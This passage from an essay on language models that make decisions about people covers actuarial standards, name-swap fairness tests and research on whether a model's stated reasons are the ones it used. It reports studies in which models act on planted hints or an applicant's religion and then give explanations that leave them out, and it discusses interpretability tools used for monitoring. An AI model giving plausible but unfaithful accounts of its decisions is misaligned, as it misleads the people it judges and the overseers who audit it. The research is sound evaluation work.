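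Neither company lists the facts a model may use against a person or says what evidence would make a fact relevant. OpenAI's "relevant and justified" standard is close to what an actuary would call a rational explanation, but the model has to make the judgment in each case, and no reviewer sees that judgment. Models also don't always follow written rules. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested discriminated despite explicit instructions not to, and their stated reasons never mentioned race or sex.

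### Whether actuarial standards can carry over

The best argument for applying actuarial standards to language models is that a company can make a model's decisions work more like an insurer's. Basu and Chakraborty had models fill in a form with named facts, such as a borrower's credit score and debts, and used a fixed rule to turn the form into a decision. A reviewer would then have a list again, and could check whether each fact predicts the outcome, whether anyone can explain the link, and whether the law allows using that fact.

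This made seven of nine models more consistent. With the form, the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's decisions that changed with an irrelevant detail fell from 5.3 to 0.2 percent. For GPT-5.2 it rose from 3.7 to 6.2 percent, probably because the model filled in the form inconsistently. A form also helps less when its entries are themselves judgments. In one finance case the model had to record whether a company's fundamentals were "strong", so it still made much of the decision. And a fixed rule cannot allow for unusual circumstances that the form leaves out, although noticing them is one of the main reasons to use a language model.

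A company that wants to keep the free reading could treat the model's overall score as a single variable, as insurers do with credit-based insurance scores. It could record the scores for a year without acting on them, hire as it did before, and check whether the scores predict how long people stay. This would at least force it to choose a target. But a credit-based score applies fixed weights to known facts, while the meaning of the language model's score may change when someone rewrites the instructions or the developer updates the model. The year's evidence would then be out of date.

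The argument against applying the actuarial standards to language models is that the standards depend on a stable list of variables. To meet the main test in Standard No. 12, actuaries need many people who share a characteristic, and it has to mean the same thing each time. A language model may turn down an applicant because of a remark in her cover letter that nobody else has made, so there is no group of people who made it whose average results could show whether it matters. Asking for a rational explanation instead would achieve little, because a language model can produce a plausible one for almost anything.

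This is a convincing objection to requiring evidence for every ground in advance. It doesn't show that a company should be free to use a model without evidence that its scores predict anything, or that limits on particular traits are unenforceable. Human recruiters have no list of variables either, and they would notice if an employer gave them the same 1,000 applications twice. An employer can do this with a model, provided the applications look real enough that the model processes them normally.

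The value of testing a model for the influence of names, dialects and colleges depends on the decision. Such a test leaves other influences unexamined, which may be tolerable when a model sorts applications and a person reads the ones it would refuse. It is a poor basis for refusing someone insurance or parole, where the company or court could use a short list of facts and justify each one. Employers that let a model read applications freely could run each application twice under the same name, as Nghiem and colleagues suggest, and have a person decide the cases this catches. It would catch about three-quarters of the cases in which a different name would greatly change the model's assessment, without anyone having to know the applicant's race.

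## Whether a model's stated reasons are the reasons it used

An employer that runs each application twice under different names can find out whether the name changed a decision, but not what the model relied on in the other decisions. The employer could ask the model for its reasons, since a language model will produce an explanation for any decision. A rule about which reasons may count against a person would then depend on whether those explanations are true. *Faithful reasoning* is stated reasoning that reports the considerations behind the model's answer.

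### Faithful, plausible and correct

Suppose a model refuses a woman a loan and writes that her debt payments, at 42 percent of her income, are too high. The reason is plausible because a loan officer would accept it. It is correct if the figure is accurate and borrowers at that level default more often. It is faithful only if the 42 percent helped produce the refusal. A model that had refused her because of her religion could write the same sentence, and it would be just as plausible and correct.

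A faithful reason can also be wrong. If the model had misread 24 percent as 42 percent, a faithful explanation would include the wrong figure, and the person being assessed could ask for a correction.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale is evidence only that a model can write rationales. In some experiments, people also gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made, after researchers secretly switched the outcomes. So a loan officer's explanation may be unfaithful too, but a model's explanation is much easier to test by giving the model the same case again with one fact changed.

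### The planted-cue experiment

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so they plant one and see whether the model reports it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and writes out its reasoning first. Researchers call this written reasoning a *chain of thought*. Suppose the model picks B.
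2. The researchers add a cue that should not matter, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and ask again.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. They check, usually with another language model, whether the new reasoning mentions the professor. If it doesn't, they count it as unfaithful.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of experiment well known in 2023. They either arranged the sample questions so that the right answer was always A or had the user suggest an answer. On 13 reasoning tasks, the accuracy of two early models fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the cue. On questions about people, the models defended answers that matched stereotypes without mentioning them.

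Anthropic repeated the experiment in 2025 with *reasoning models*, which developers train to think at length in writing before answering. According to its paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote that they saw no hints even when a hint had changed their answer.

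Reasoning models produce both thinking and a final answer, and a company may show people only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 such models. The model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its answer in 55.4 percent of cases, and in neither in 11.8 percent. Someone who saw only the answer would have learned about the hint in about a third of the cases.

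### Unfaithful or just incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava think researchers have read too much into these results. A short text cannot report everything that happens inside a large model, so reasoning that does not mention the professor may be incomplete without being false. In their own tests, at least 80 percent of the explanations were unfaithful by the usual measure. But when they replaced some of those explanations with three dots, the model often changed its answer, so the text had influenced the answer in those cases.

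They also sampled many explanations for each question. With 16 attempts, one small model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning the professor at least once, although two others stayed below 50 percent. When the hint was in a technical label or a visual mark instead, extra attempts made little difference.

This is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning altogether, but it does little to help the person a model has judged. If the model's explanation leaves out that it used her religion, she has the same complaint whether the cause was compression or something worse. A reason that appears once in 16 attempts is also of little use to someone who gets one letter. American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and a notice that left out a decisive one would not meet that requirement even if everything in it were true.

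### Tests on loans, jobs and incomes

Most planted-cue experiments use quiz questions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* applied the idea to decisions about people by checking whether models cited the traits that changed their decisions. One test added a sentence about the applicant's religion to 2,500 invented loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as decisive in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

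Some of those decisions may have changed by chance, and a faithful explanation of a chance change would not mention religion. Suppose that 350 of the 2,500 changed, 221 in favor of the minority religion and 129 against it, which gives about the same gap. If the 129 were due to chance, about 129 of the 221 probably were too, and religion made the difference in only about 92 cases. Religion would have appeared in about 43 of the 350 explanations. Even if all 43 were among the 92, it would have been missing from more than half of the explanations that should have mentioned it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the general point that a model's answers and explanations vary from one run to the next, so a single run is weak evidence either way.

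A model that mentions a trait is not necessarily more faithful to its actual reasons. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. When Grok judged loans, it often noted such facts and called them irrelevant. The researchers counted these responses as mentions, but a model can call a fact irrelevant and still be influenced by it.

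Having a model write out its reasoning can also change its decision. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) had three models predict people's incomes, reoffending and credit-card defaults from real records, with and without written reasoning. They then changed only the person's recorded sex or race. This altered 688 of 41,404 predictions (1.7 percent) without reasoning and 3,576 (8.6 percent) with it. Reasoning removed the influence of sex or race in 620 cases and created it in 3,508.

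To see how this happened, Pan and colleagues interrupted the models after each tenth of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. The gap between the predictions for the two versions of a person grew as the reasoning went on, but the gaps between whole groups barely changed, and reasoning widened about as many of them as it narrowed. Many of the changes must therefore have canceled out, which suggests that long reasoning made the predictions less stable as well as more prejudiced.

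Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer the best evidence in favor of models' explanations. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to quit. Other language models then predicted each model's answer about a slightly different person, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

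(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 75 percent of the time without the explanation and 82 percent with it, the explanation removes 7 of the 25 percentage points of error, for a score of 28 percent. The actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, so its own explanations probably contained some information that an outsider could not have guessed.

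But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that every observer predicted wrongly. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, saying it would not take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Such cases were not mostly about prejudice. In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. So the explanations are useful to an auditor who reads thousands of them, but a rejected applicant gets only one and cannot tell whether it is misleading.

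### A story for any factor

In the earlier example of the actuary with 20 variables, a plausible story raised the chance that a link was real only from 50 to 56 percent, because she could also explain most coincidences. If a language model could write a plausible story for every link, real or not, its story would leave the chance at 50 percent.

Models seem prone to explaining patterns that aren't there. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo et al., 2025) asked five models to explain "the regularity" in 100 series of random numbers. Answering that the numbers were random counted as a success, but the models succeeded only 27 percent of the time on average, with individual models ranging from zero to 52 percent. The wording of the question invited a false answer, but asking a model why an applicant's car color matters does the same.

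*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested models that judge written summaries. It changed the labels attached to the summaries and found that the models frequently wrote explanations to fit the new labels. The study did not involve decisions about people and reported no margins of error. Still, an employer that decided first and then asked a model to justify the decision should expect similar results.

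### Whether readers are persuaded

A false explanation does more harm if people believe it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. Participants judged each candidate on their own first, then saw an AI system's recommendation and decided again. In the second half, they also saw a rating of the candidate's personality and were told that the AI system did not have it.

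Participants who saw only the recommendation agreed with it 77.3 percent of the time in the second half. Those who also saw the AI system's reasoning agreed about 81 percent of the time, whether the reasoning was brief or long. They also made poorer use of what they knew. The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15 points with long reasoning. These effects are modest, but they count against the hope that a human reviewer will catch a model's mistakes by reading its reasons.

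*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reading a language model's argument for or against an answer shifted how plausible people rated that answer, even on matters of common sense. The finding is based on 3,000 ratings.

Not every study finds that explanations change decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users welcomed and looked at the explanations but did not accept significantly more of the system's suggestions. They seemed to treat an explanation as reassurance rather than as evidence to check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that experts may react differently from their online participants, so the size of the effect on recruiters and loan officers is unknown. Neither result suggests that readers can tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one.

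### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for a model's reasons in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into ordinary language. One copy of the model turns a list of activations into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the list from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about what the model was representing.

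These texts revealed traits that a model had inferred about its users, such as gender and occupation. A similar tool might show an auditor that a model had guessed an applicant's sex from her hobbies, even if sex never appeared in its written reasoning. But the training directly rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the numbers, not for being true. To show that the model used an inferred trait, someone still has to alter the activations and see whether the decision changes, as Karvonen and Marks did for race.

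Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If other models follow this pattern, their written reasons may reveal less about their decisions, and evidence from inside the models will matter more.

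Even an accurate account of a model's decision might list many small influences and give an applicant no reason she could contest. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how strongly models represented attributes such as expertise while they made hiring decisions. Many of the attributes influenced the decisions, but the strength of each differed only slightly between accepted and rejected candidates.

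### Three demands on a system that judges people

A regulator could ask a company that uses AI to judge people for any of three things.

| Demand | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A stated reason | Almost none | The reason may be plausible but false |
| A stated reason that survives a counterfactual test | Many reruns, and a list of influences to test | It misses small influences and those nobody thought of |
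| A decision procedure restricted to approved grounds | Evidence for every ground, and less flexibility | Judgments and proxies can bring excluded facts back in |

A stated reason is worth having even if it may not be the one the model used, because the person being judged can check the facts in it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small models answer quiz questions by choosing between candidates, such as films, and say what was missing from a rejected candidate's profile. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the "missing" fact was in the profile. A job applicant rejected for lacking a certificate could point to the line where she had listed it. But if the stated fact is true and the real reason was something else, she has no way to find out.

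To meet the second demand, the company should change the stated fact and see whether the decision changes, then change facts left out of the stated reason and see whether the decision stays the same. Suppose a model accepts debt payments of up to 45 percent of income from members of one religion but only 40 percent from everyone else. It refuses the woman whose payments are 42 percent, and the stated reason is her debts. If the company lowers her payments to 38 percent, the model approves her, so the stated reason passes the first test. But the model would also have approved her at 42 percent if she had belonged to the favored religion, which the company would discover only by changing her religion in the second test.

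Rastogi tested the first part by adding a sentence that supplied the missing fact. In one set of tests, this changed the models' choices more than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. In two others, the difference was not statistically significant. Because irrelevant sentences sometimes changed the choice too, a company needs to make the same comparison before it concludes that a model used its stated reason.

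To test 20 possible influences on the decision about one applicant, a company would need 210 answers if it ran her original application and each altered version ten times. It would still probably miss an influence as small as the 3.7-point effect of religion, which the researchers measured over 2,500 applications. So it makes sense to test the whole system for small influences before using it, and to keep individual tests for people who contest a decision. Tests can also confirm that a model used a reason even when the reason is a bad one, such as refusing people for having red upholstery.

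Under the third demand, the company records only facts that someone has approved and applies a fixed rule to them, such as refusing anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income. The stated reason is faithful because anyone can redo the calculation. The company also has to justify each ground before using it, which means answering the actuaries' questions about prediction, explanation and permission again. If a language model fills in entries that call for judgment, such as "stable employment", those entries need the second kind of test. An approved fact may also be a proxy for something else.

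The rule would also refuse the woman if her payments were 42 percent only because of a loan she would finish repaying next month. The lender could use a model to review her whole file and flag this to a loan officer. Only the officer could make an exception to the rule, and would have to record why. The officer's written reason might be no more faithful than a model's, but a colleague could check that the loan was about to end.
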